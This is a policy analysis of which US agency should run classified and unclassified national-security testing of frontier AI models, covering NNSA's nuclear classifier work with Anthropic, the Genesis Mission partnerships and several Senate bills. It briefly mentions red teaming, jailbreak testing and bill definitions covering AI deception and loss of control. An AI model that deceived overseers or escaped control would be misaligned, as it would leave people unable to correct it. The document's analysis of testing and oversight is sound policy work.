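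As an example of success, Anthropic reported that the classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts sent to Claude by Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but professional testers asking obviously dangerous questions are easier to catch than a patient spy. Anthropic concluded that the classifier performed well on real traffic but did not publish detection or error rates for that traffic.

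### Is nuclear knowledge the real obstacle?

Some nuclear experts doubt that a model's knowledge of bomb design is the main danger. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research centre, argues in *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025) that a terrorist group might be able to build a crude device from information that is already public. Such a group lacks the necessary plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments keep behind guards and fortified barriers. If so, a chatbot that explains bomb design removes only a lesser obstacle.

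The Vienna centre held workshops in 2025 with the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, where nuclear security experts made the same point. According to the Forum's *Research Update* (2026), testing and strengthening the defences of nuclear sites may make more sense than concentrating on what AI models can do. AI companies might welcome this conclusion because it leaves much of the work to others, but it came from the nuclear experts and has a long history in their field. Zhang and Henderson recount how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources in 1976 to show that plutonium needed better protection.

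The Vienna centre's argument is about terrorists, but a government may already have the material and want help with a better design. NNSA's secret knowledge is most valuable in that case, although a government with its own physicists would also need less help from a chatbot. NNSA's remit also includes radiological weapons, such as explosives that scatter radioactive material, and these weapons don't require plutonium or enriched uranium.

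AI might also help someone get the material. The workshop experts identified three ways in which a model could weaken the protection of nuclear sites:

- gathering scattered public information to find weak points in a site's layout, operations or suppliers;
- planning an attack and simulating ways past several layers of security;
- writing convincing false messages to deceive staff or recruit an insider.

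Testing for these abilities requires more knowledge of guards, control systems and supply chains than of warheads. The Frontier Model Forum sees such testing as a way to make progress without the most highly classified information, although many details of site security are also sensitive. It wants companies, governments and outside groups to develop shared tests that use no secret information. These tests would overlap with work on hacking and infrastructure, which would weaken NNSA's claim to run them alone.

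The experts' objection is a good reason to spend less on tests of bomb design and more on tests of theft and sabotage, but it doesn't make NIST a better place for the remaining bomb-design tests. Companies still can't write those tests properly without secret information, as the Forum acknowledges.

### Other developers and the break with Anthropic

Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy its arrangement with NNSA and promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily adopt the classifier, but there is little public evidence that they have. The Forum now has a programme on AI and nuclear risk. According to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, it publishes material only after expert review, because a careless paper could inform or inspire an attacker. Other developers may therefore have worked with NNSA without announcing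 it.

The alternative is for a company to run its own nuclear tests, as OpenAI has disclosed doing for o1, its 2024 reasoning model. OpenAI recruited nine experts in radiological and nuclear subjects to question a version that it hadn't trained to refuse. They used unclassified information, some of it potentially sensitive. This kind of test can show that a model contains too much knowledge of published science, but it can't reliably show whether the model has derived something secret.

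OpenAI later gave DOE's laboratories access to its models and promised that cleared researchers would advise on AI safety and on which uses to allow, as Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported. Under this arrangement OpenAI advises a customer, which is different from having its models independently tested.

A dispute unrelated to nuclear testing put the arrangement with Anthropic in doubt in 2026. The company wouldn't let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions, because it wanted assurances about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). Agencies had six months to phase it out. NNSA said that DOE was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic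 technology" (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

It isn't publicly clear how the review affected the red teaming or the classifier. Anthropic could presumably keep running a classifier it already had, but NNSA would need access to Claude to test new versions. The June 2026 memorandum lets agencies grant waivers of up to a year when they cut off a company for breaking the new policy on national security AI, and the White House lists testing arrangements among the possible grounds.

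CAISI still tested Anthropic models that year, so the dispute didn't end all government testing of them. But DOE's best-known testing partnership depended on Anthropic's standing with the White House, and moving the testing centre into DOE would not change that.

### The laboratories' work on AI security and the power grid

Some of the laboratories' other AI testing sounds like frontier testing but has a different purpose. Oak Ridge opened its Center for AI Security Research in 2023 to study the weaknesses of AI systems and the threats they create. Much of this kind of research is about whether an attacker could fool or corrupt an AI system that an agency relies on. This research is useful, but a model that is very hard to fool may still explain how to make a nerve agent.

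Livermore's testbeds are mainly for AI in the energy sector. The laboratory runs one called Mjölnir for DOE's cybersecurity and emergency office. In July 2026, the laboratory and the office announced an extension called Stormbreaker, which tests language models and AI agents in simulated power systems and in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment (Department of Energy, *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026).

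Stormbreaker lets users keep the model the same and change the instructions, the tools or the simulated environment, one at a time, to see which affects the result. Changing the tools, for example, can show whether a model failed only because it had poor ones. Users can also make a task steadily harder until the model fails.

DOE offers Stormbreaker to utilities, grid operators and technology suppliers, among others. A utility might use it to test whether an AI agent can safely help defend a control room. DOE says it can also show how well AI would help an attacker, so it could become part of testing frontier models. But DOE announced it as a service for companies that run infrastructure, and the announcement included no results for any named model.

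### Chemical and biological risks

The case for giving DOE a broader role depends largely on chemistry and biology, where its record is much thinner. The 2024 memorandum gave DOE, NIST's institute and the Department of Homeland Security 210 days to write a plan for secret tests of chemical and biological risks, and gave DOE 270 days to set up a pilot project with the facilities to run them. The White House also wanted safeguards so that other countries wouldn't mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons. This concern is serious because DOE builds nuclear weapons and the United States has renounced biological and chemical ones.

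Those deadlines fell in May and July 2025, and there is little public information about the outcome of either project. The agreement with Commerce still provides for DOE to carry out chemical and biological evaluations, but Commerce leads the unclassified ones.

The laboratories have done some biology work with developers. One division at Los Alamos was studying how researchers could safely use models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o in bioscience, according to Engadget's article on the OpenAI partnership. That work is closer to frontier testing than the grid testbeds are, because it concerns a general-purpose commercial model. However, studying how researchers can use a model safely only partly shows how much it would help someone with bad intentions.

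Developers have also worked with other partners. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document it published with the model, describes biology tests developed with the non-profit SecureBio, the consultancy Deloitte and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, among others. Outside specialists in chemical and biological defence also red-teamed the model. The card's summary of the most serious risks covers chemical and biological weapons and AI acting autonomously, but gives no finding on nuclear weapons.

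These tests show that a company can do a lot of biology testing without a national laboratory, but could use help with chemistry. Two of the chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero out of four. A national laboratory could supply a larger panel of experienced chemists, which might show whether the third expert's score was accurate or due to bad luck or a lack of skill with the model.

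Another test measured whether the model could design DNA fragments that would get past DNA suppliers' screening and then assemble into a dangerous virus. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten viruses. Anthropic plans to drop the test, partly because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the design would work in real life. A laboratory could test this by building harmless designs of similar difficulty and checking whether they work. Some DOE laboratories have the biologists and equipment to do so, and this work would give the department a stronger case for a role in biology testing than its nuclear record does.

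## 2025: testing stays at Commerce and the laboratories become partners of AI companies

While NNSA and Anthropic were developing the nuclear classifier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the AI Safety Institute at NIST rather than closing it or proposing to move its tests to another department. He renamed it and gave it a mandate with more emphasis on foreign competition.

Under the Genesis Mission, DOE instead became a close partner of the companies whose models the government tests, which makes it harder to present DOE as a neutral judge of those models.

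### From AISI to CAISI

Lutnick announced the change on June 3, 2025, complaining that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) six tasks:

- sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons;
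- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and track the use of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
- look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- write guidelines on AI security and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- coordinate with DOE, the Pentagon, Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office on test methods and on the tests themselves;
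- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

The statement limited CAISI's lead to unclassified tests and didn't name anyone to lead the classified ones. DOE still led classified tests for nuclear risks, because Biden's 2024 memorandum remained in force. CAISI's duty to coordinate gave DOE no say over which models CAISI tested or what it concluded, and didn't oblige the laboratories to lend their experts.

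Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. MacKenzie was right about the testing of dangerous capabilities, which continued almost unchanged. Carvao's reading fits the international work better. The old institute had helped set up a network of foreign institutes to agree on ways of measuring risk, and the new one was also supposed to argue against foreign rules.

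### Why it stayed at Commerce

Commerce came close to giving a reason for keeping AI testing only once, when it promised that the change would let it use its "vast scientific and industrial expertise" to evaluate AI. That expertise suggests Commerce could do the job, but DOE has vast scientific expertise too, and the statement did not compare the two departments. Later that month, NIST showed its advisers a slide confirming that the centre would stay, but again gave no reason.

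MacKenzie attributed the institute's survival to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. That support explains why Lutnick didn't close the institute, but it explains less well why he didn't move it. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made the fullest argument for the location almost a year later. Its head of global policy, Aaron Cooper, called CAISI the "right institutional home" for evaluating models and for bringing companies together voluntarily, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). He added that a strong CAISI could help with international cooperation. Companies' willingness to take part matters a great deal while testing is voluntary, but that argument favours any agency that doesn't regulate AI, including DOE.

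The new tasks probably helped keep the centre at Commerce. NIST already set standards, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at Commerce, benefits from knowing how good Chinese models are. Under the statement, CAISI was to work with that bureau. Moving the centre to DOE would have separated it from both NIST and the bureau, and put its small staff and its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic at risk. The administration could have kept the centre at Commerce for these reasons without concluding that NIST was better than DOE at judging weapons risks.

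### The AI Action Plan

The White House confirmed the choice on July 23, 2025, in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a long list of recommendations to federal agencies. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, sets out who was to do what. In testing and related work, the two departments' shares were as follows:

| Task | Commerce (NIST and CAISI) | DOE |
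|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models for national security risks | CAISI leads | Not named, but national security agencies are to collaborate |
| Building a national system for AI evaluation | Takes part | Takes part |
| Research on how models work, how to control them and how to protect them from attack | CAISI takes part | Not named |
| Testbeds for AI in sectors such as farming, transport and health care | Not named | Shares the work with the National Science Foundation |
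| Secure computing for research on restricted government data | Not named | Shares the work with the National Science Foundation |
| Standards for high-security data centres | Takes part | Not named |
| Intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | CAISI takes part | Takes part |

The first row matters most. Lutnick's statement had mentioned hacking, biology and chemistry, while the plan extended CAISI's lead to radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Taken literally, this conflicts with the 2024 memorandum, but the two are compatible if CAISI dealt with the companies and ran the overall programme while NNSA ran the nuclear tests, much as the departments had agreed in 2024. The plan only made recommendations, so it could not take the nuclear assignment away from DOE.

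DOE's testbeds were meant to show whether an AI system works well enough to use in fields such as farming or health care, which has little to do with whether a chatbot could help someone build a weapon. The National Science Foundation has since funded testbeds in agriculture, transport, disaster response and wireless systems, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

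The plan also recommended that NIST, CAISI, DOE, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. They would therefore compete for these researchers with one another and with AI companies, which could already offer more money.

### The Genesis Mission

Four months later, on November 24, 2025, President Trump gave DOE a much larger task by signing Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes the mission's aim as using AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. The order made the energy secretary responsible for carrying out the mission and gave the President's science adviser general leadership across agencies.

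The mission centres on the American Science and Security Platform, which is supposed to connect DOE's supercomputers, commercial cloud computing, the government's scientific data and automated laboratories. Researchers would train scientific models on the data and use AI agents to propose experiments, some of which robotic laboratories could run. Much of this resembles FASST, but the mission has a presidential order behind it.

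The order set a series of deadlines for the energy secretary:

- Within 60 days (January 23, 2026), list at least 20 scientific and technical challenges, in fields including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors.
- Within 90 days (February 22), identify the government and industry computers available to the mission.
- Within 120 days (March 24), choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add data from universities, companies and other agencies.
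- Within 240 days (July 22), review the laboratories' capacity for experiments directed by AI.
- Within 270 days (August 21), try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one of the challenges.
- Within a year, and every year after that, report to the President.

None of these tasks involves testing a commercial frontier model for danger. The order's "Evaluation and Reporting" section requires a yearly report on the mission's progress, covering whether the platform works, who uses it, what they discover and how the partnerships with companies are going. The report doesn't have to cover the safety of the models.

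Even so, the order required DOE to provide several things that a tester would need. The platform must be able to run large models in secure computing environments. DOE must also write standard agreements for sharing models with outside partners and set strict rules for vetting the people who use its systems. The 2024 memorandum had similarly called for a quick and secure way to move companies' models into DOE's facilities. If DOE ever expanded its testing programme, it could reuse the contracts and computers from Genesis, though the order didn't direct it to do so.

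Genesis also affects how much money DOE has for testing. Zhang reported that Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who runs the mission, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. If established research programmes feared for their budgets, a new testing group outside the mission would have a hard time getting funded.

### The laboratories' agreements with AI companies

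Genesis depends heavily on AI companies. On December 18, 2025, DOE announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). All five have also agreed to let the centre at NIST test their models. Several cloud providers and chipmakers such as NVIDIA and AMD also signed memorandums with DOE.

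These memorandums record an interest in working together, and the details differ by company. Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership on energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity, which it thought could affect work at all 17 laboratories. Two months later, Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 employees, and in use or on trial at Lawrence Berkeley, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). FedScoop reported that Idaho National Laboratory was trying it for coding and other tasks. OpenAI's reasoning models run on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for national security research, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*.

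The President's February 2026 order to stop using Anthropic's technology interrupted one of these relationships. By June, a list of Genesis partners on the Department of Energy's website included OpenAI, Google and xAI but no longer Anthropic. In October, Anthropic was again among the mission's contributors.

In the October announcement, eleven of the companies also committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium, which DOE had set up in February to bring companies and researchers together (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). NVIDIA promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. The true value is hard to judge because companies usually price their own credits, which may cost them much less than the stated amount.

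Companies take part in the research too. DOE required large teams applying to its $293 million funding call to have a private partner. Companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profits in the first 278 team awards, according to Wilkinson.

DOE and its laboratories also help the companies. According to CSIS, Congress gave DOE $150 million in 2025 to prepare scientific data and build AI models with industry. The companies are running short of good training data, and the laboratories have decades of measurements and can produce more data by simulation. DOE also plans to let private developers build AI data centres on its land, according to the department's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

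### Could DOE judge its partners' models?

DOE now buys AI companies' products, accepts their computing credits, supplies them with data and land, and promotes their models to scientists. Anyone who argues for making DOE the government's main tester has to address this conflict of interest.

If a tester at Livermore found that a partner's new model could give a chemist real help with a nerve agent, the finding might delay the model's release. It might also embarrass a company that the energy secretary had praised in public and raise awkward questions about the laboratory's own use of the model. Even without hiding the result, a manager under these pressures could ask for another round of tests, narrow the questions, or decide that the evidence was too uncertain to send to the White House before the launch.

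Secrecy makes the problem worse because hardly anyone outside DOE could check a classified test for signs of such pressure. The money is also large compared with government spending on testing. OpenAI's $200 million commitment alone is about 13 times the centre's 2026 budget. There is no public evidence that DOE has ever softened a finding to please a partner, but so few findings are public that it would be hard to tell.

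#### Commerce promotes the industry too

Commerce arguably has the same conflict. The House Science Committee's paper lists Commerce among the agencies running the American AI Exports Program, which helps companies sell American chips, models and cloud services abroad. Commerce also helps identify and finance large data centre projects.

NIST itself does some of this work. It houses the office that administers government investments in semiconductor manufacturing, and in 2025 it took over the management of $7.4 billion in semiconductor research funds. Even the testing centre has a promotional role, since Lutnick told it to "enhance U.S. innovation" and to oppose foreign regulation. FedScoop reported that Commerce employees also use Claude.

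So moving testing between DOE and Commerce wouldn't produce a disinterested tester, though CAISI would be closer to one as long as Commerce's leaders don't interfere with its findings. CAISI's main product is its assessments, and it can do them well even if a particular model is dangerous. Genesis depends on good, available frontier models, and Gil's success depends on how much scientists achieve with them.

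#### Voluntary access creates its own pressure

Apart from its role in promotion, the centre also depends on the companies for access to their models. As long as that access is voluntary, a company might withhold its next model from a tester that published harsh findings about an earlier one.

DOE would face this pressure too, though its partnerships might give it some leverage. A company that wants laboratory data or a data centre site has more to lose by refusing a test than one that deals only with NIST, and DOE could in principle make testing a condition of partnership. But the Genesis order did not require that, and a department trying to attract partners may be reluctant to add conditions.

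#### Close work builds expertise

The strongest reply in DOE's favour is that people learn about models by using them. A physicist who works with Claude every day will notice where it makes mistakes in plasma physics and where it has suddenly improved. Laboratory scientists have had early access to new models at "AI Jam Sessions" held with companies, according to DOE's 2025 strategy. The strategy also describes models that DOE is building for its nonproliferation work, partly to assess the nuclear risks of companies' models. The nuclear classifier also came out of close cooperation between NNSA and a developer.

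This experience is valuable, but most of it comes from trying to make a model useful for legitimate work rather than testing it for danger. Testing could also benefit from it without DOE being in charge, since laboratory scientists could write and grade questions for a test that CAISI runs.

NNSA and Genesis are already somewhat separate within DOE, since NNSA partly governs itself and Gil runs Genesis from the department's science side. But DOE counts NNSA among the participants in Genesis, and both answer to the energy secretary. It would be a firmer safeguard for NNSA to send its results to someone outside the department who is cleared to read them. The non-binding 2024 agreement with Commerce already provides for such briefings on nuclear-related AI tests.

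### The security risks of the partnerships

Close ties to AI companies also create security risks for the laboratories. In the CSIS analysis, Jacob Wentz supports the partnerships but warns that they put the companies' model weights near the laboratories' nuclear knowledge, and both are valuable targets. The classified weapons systems are on isolated networks, but much of the AI work around them uses shared cloud tools, data stores and computing clusters with weaker protection. A spy who broke in to steal a company's model might also get information related to nuclear weapons.

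Wentz also worries that the government could mistake a break-in meant to steal commercial secrets for reconnaissance of nuclear systems, and might then retaliate much more forcefully than it would over ordinary industrial espionage. He thinks this prospect could deter some attackers but make any attack that does happen more dangerous. The deterrence claim seems weaker, because a spy who expects to stay anonymous has less reason to fear retaliation, and Wentz acknowledges that it is often hard to establish who carried out a cyberattack.

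His more practical point is that as the laboratories' own systems become harder to break into, attackers will look for easier ways in through the companies and universities that share the data. Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has already used stolen software keys and cloud accounts to collect sensitive data from other targets. The planned American Science Cloud, a shared system for government, academic and industry data, would add more entry points.

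Wentz weighs these risks against some benefits for defence. AI models running on the laboratories' computers could find problems in the nuclear stockpile earlier or detect intrusions as they happen. Sandia is also developing AI tools for threat detection and decision support in nuclear command and control.

He recommends that Congress renew the law protecting companies that share cyberthreat information with the government, and that officials designate frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure. He also recommends requiring strict approval and identity checks for access to the science cloud and keeping the most sensitive data at the laboratories. The Genesis order includes similar requirements for vetting users and controlling access to data, so the government has accepted that last recommendation, at least in principle.

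These measures mainly protect shared research, and a testing programme would need stricter ones. A developer that gave a laboratory unreleased weights would want them kept off any system the laboratory shares with its Genesis partners, because some of those partners compete with the developer.

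## Bills that would give testing to the Energy Department, 2023 to 2025

While DOE was forming partnerships with AI companies, some members of Congress wanted it to test those companies' models. One group of senators proposed testbeds that DOE would share with NIST, another listed DOE among four possible regulators, and two senators wrote a bill that would require developers to submit their largest models to DOE. Congress has passed none of these proposals.

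### Shared testbeds: the TEST AI Act

On October 30, 2023, the day Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Senator Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat from New Mexico, introduced the *TEST AI Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023) with colleagues from both parties. Under the bill, NIST would set up testbeds in coordination with the energy secretary, and the Commerce and Energy departments would sign a memorandum giving NIST and other agencies access to the DOE staff, facilities and other resources they needed. The order also directed NIST to coordinate with DOE on testbeds, but the bill would have made DOE's cooperation a legal duty that a later president couldn't revoke.

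The original text provided for a classified testbed where necessary, tests to support federal oversight of AI systems, and yearly assessments of how people might misuse AI, especially to spread weapons of mass destruction.

The sponsors based their case for DOE on its resources. The Office of Senator Luján argued in *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act* that only DOE had enough computing power and data to build and test advanced AI. It also said DOE had the government's strongest technical expertise in AI. NIST would contribute its experience in managing AI risks and help design the testbeds.

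This claim conflates building models with testing them. DOE may well have been the only civilian agency that could have trained a large model on its own machines in 2023, but NIST's centre has since tested leading American and Chinese models without owning a supercomputer. The part of the claim about data is right for nuclear weapons but doubtful for hacking and biology.

Luján and three of the co-sponsors, Dick Durbin, Jim Risch and Marsha Blackburn, all represent states with at least one laboratory. They launched a Senate National Labs Caucus to raise the laboratories' profile, according to Luján's office. These local ties may help explain why the sponsors described DOE as indispensable and NIST as merely helpful, though they don't refute the sponsors' argument.

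The Senate Commerce Committee approved a rewritten bill on July 31, 2024, according to AIP's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*. NIST's director and the energy secretary would now jointly run a pilot programme that would end after seven years. It would focus mainly on AI that federal agencies used or were considering, which is a different task from testing whether a new commercial model could help a terrorist. The rewritten bill kept the classified testbed but dropped the yearly misuse assessments, and it changed the purpose of testing from supporting "Federal oversight" to supporting agencies' "adoption and use" of AI. The bill reached the Senate calendar on December 17, 2024, and expired when that Congress ended less than three weeks later.

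Luján's group tried again in May 2025 with the *TEST AI Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It puts NIST back in the lead, in coordination with DOE, to develop standards for evaluating the AI that federal agencies use. The Office of Senator Durbin (2025) presented this as groundwork for broader national standards. NIST would get access to DOE's resources only "as determined by the Secretary of Energy", so DOE could decide how much help to give. The bill drops the classified testbed and the reference to weapons of mass destruction, and it authorises no money.

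The timetable is also tight. The departments would have 180 days to sign a memorandum and another 90 to set up a working group, which would then have a year to write a strategy. NIST would have to develop the testbeds within two years of enactment, leaving it about three months if every earlier step took all the time allowed. PolicySoup's legislation-tracking page, *TEST AI Act of 2025*, lists the bill as still in committee.

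The *American Leadership in AI Act* (H.R. 8516; U.S. Congress, 2026), a much larger House bill from April 2026, does not carry the TEST AI Act forward. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Its table of contents includes a DOE research programme but no joint testbed pilot. The bill would give CAISI a legal basis at NIST for six years and authorise $10 million for fiscal year 2027. NIST's director would coordinate with the energy secretary and four other officials, and would use computing from federal laboratories "as appropriate". The computing provision is the part of the CAISI section closest to Luján's idea, but it doesn't require DOE to provide anything.

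### A menu of overseers: the Romney framework

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed rules for frontier models without deciding who should enforce them. Romney called the framework a "starting point for discussion" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Reed's office. The senators invited responses until May 17.

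The rules would apply to future models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (steps of arithmetic), the threshold Executive Order 14110 used for its reporting rules. Developers would have to notify the overseer before training such a model, protect it from theft and obtain a licence before releasing it. A low-risk model might qualify for open release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers. The overseer would consider only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks.

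AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), an archived copy, lists four possible overseers:

- An interagency body, modelled on the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. It could use each agency's specialists while keeping the agencies coordinated.
- The Department of Commerce, which could use NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security.
- DOE, which has expertise in high-performance computing, oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with Restricted Data and other secrets.
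- A new agency, because the risks of frontier models are new and don't fit neatly into any existing agency's remit.

The entry for Commerce lists two bureaus but gives no reason to prefer them. DOE's entry gives the most reasons, but they are mainly about running tests and keeping secrets. Much of the job was licensing, and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security already licenses exports. DOE's history is another reason for caution. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, largely because it was both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Reactor licensing went to a new commission, and most of the remaining work later passed to DOE.

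Wherever Congress put the overseer, the senators wanted it to employ AI scientists and borrow experts from other agencies. The choice of department therefore mattered less, because DOE's weapons experts could take part even if the overseer was outside DOE.

#### The choice of Commerce

In December 2024 the four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, chose the Commerce Department. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) would have created an AI Safety Review Office there, under a Senate-confirmed official with national security experience. Because the new office would have done the regulating, NIST could have stayed out of regulation. The AI Safety Institute could still have given developers advice and technical help. DOE, NNSA and six other bodies would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. The sponsors in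 effect combined the Commerce option with much of the interagency one. They gave no reason in the bill for preferring Commerce.

The office would have designed a test for developers to run on their own models. After receiving the results, it could have started a 90-day review, demanded more material and prohibited the release if the developer hadn't reduced the risks enough. A company could have asked for another review or appealed to the commerce secretary. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison, and breaking the rules could have cost up to $1 million a day. The bill authorised $50 million for the office.

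This design suits unclassified tests. The office couldn't have sent questions based on Restricted Data to a developer's uncleared staff. To test for nuclear weapons risks, it would have needed either a weaker test or NNSA's help with a classified one. The office might have been able to use its power to demand more material to get NNSA a copy of the model, but the bill guaranteed NNSA only a coordinating role and a place for its staff in the office. The bill expired two weeks after its introduction, and Romney left the Senate at the same time.

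#### What safety groups wanted

Safety groups cared more about the overseer's powers than about which department housed it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a non-profit that believes advanced AI could threaten human existence, answered the senators' call without naming a preferred agency. It wanted the overseer to test, starting during training, whether models might act dangerously on their own, and it wanted outside audits because "AI labs should not be responsible for grading their own homework". The senators' bill instead left testing to developers and barred the office from requiring tests for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

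In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, calls for an independent commission outside Commerce with the power to license frontier developers. In a footnote, the group accepts that Congress might instead leave the institute at Commerce or move it to DOE or Homeland Security. It rules out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies because legal limits on how they deal with Americans would make it hard for them to work with US companies.

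The Center for AI Policy, which had advised DOE to work with NIST on red teaming, praised the Commerce office in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*. At least one of these groups therefore considered DOE an acceptable home for testing, but none made it their first choice.

### The Energy Department alone: S. 2938

On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) proposed making DOE responsible for all of the testing. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Congress, 2025) would give the energy secretary 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program.

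#### What developers would have to do

The bill applies to AI systems that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and a developer's duties begin when it takes steps to start the training run. The developer must participate in the programme and, if the energy secretary asks, provide materials that may include:

- the system's underlying code;
- its training data;
- its weights;
- its "interface engine", probably a slip for inference engine, the software that runs the model;
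- detailed information about its training and design.

No one may release a covered system outside the developer's custody, whether as a product or as open weights, without meeting these duties. The fine for violations is at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit, whereas $1 million was the maximum under Romney's bill.

The bill requires a developer to participate and provide what DOE asks for, but it sets no safety criteria that a model must meet before release. DOE could find that a model gave real help with a nerve agent, report this to the developer, and still have no explicit power to stop the release. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* wrongly described the bill as banning a model's release until it meets "required safety criteria".

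DOE might be able to delay a model's release. The bill doesn't define participation, set a deadline for finishing a test or limit how much DOE can ask for. A strict energy secretary could argue that a developer hasn't participated until the tests are over, and a company facing a daily fine would probably wait. A lenient secretary could accept some paperwork and a promise of access as participation. The bill provides no appeal in either case.

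The ban also does not cover developers' internal use of their models, which is odd for a bill so concerned with loss of control. A developer could use a dangerous model for its own coding or research while DOE was still testing it, because the model would not have left the developer's custody.

The bill would also have DOE collect valuable property from companies, but it sets no security standard for storing that property and authorises no money. If DOE demanded the weights of every covered model, a spy who broke into its storage could steal several companies' work at once.

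#### What DOE would test

DOE would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The definition covers loss of control, use as a weapon by adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, deception by the AI, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". DOE has relevant experience with weapons and infrastructure, but its testing record offers little reason to think it could judge a model's effect on wages or competition. No laboratory test before release would reveal much about those effects.

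The definition of loss of control is broad enough to include any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators, which ordinary chatbots do routinely. Unless DOE decided which cases were serious, it would have to report that nearly every model was almost certain to have a loss-of-control incident.

The test methods are more conventional. DOE would offer standardised classified tests and use red teams comparable in skill to sophisticated attackers. The tests would have to include jailbreaks at least as strong as those DOE expected outside the laboratory. Where feasible, DOE would also arrange classified third-party assessments and blind evaluations. Hiding the developer's identity from evaluators would make it harder for DOE to favour its commercial partners, though experienced evaluators might recognise a model from its style.

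#### A plan for permanent oversight

DOE would use the test results to write a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, due to Congress within 360 days of enactment. The programme could take 90 days to start, so DOE might have only nine months of results by then. The plan would recommend standards, certification and licensing rules, and propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. DOE would update it at least once a year.

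DOE would also help Congress judge whether AI might reach superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, works independently for long periods and can modify itself in ways that could escape human control. If superintelligence seemed likely, DOE would develop options for the government's response, "including potential nationalization".

The programme would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, and DOE's plan would have to suggest any new office, agency or extra funding needed for permanent oversight. DOE might therefore run the testing only temporarily. It would have to advise Congress on whether to give the work to someone else, which few agencies would want to recommend.

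#### Why the sponsors chose DOE

The sponsors didn't explain why they chose DOE, either in the bill or in their announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2025). One possible reason is that the bill involves classified tests and copies of model weights. Both require secure facilities, and DOE has far more of these than NIST.

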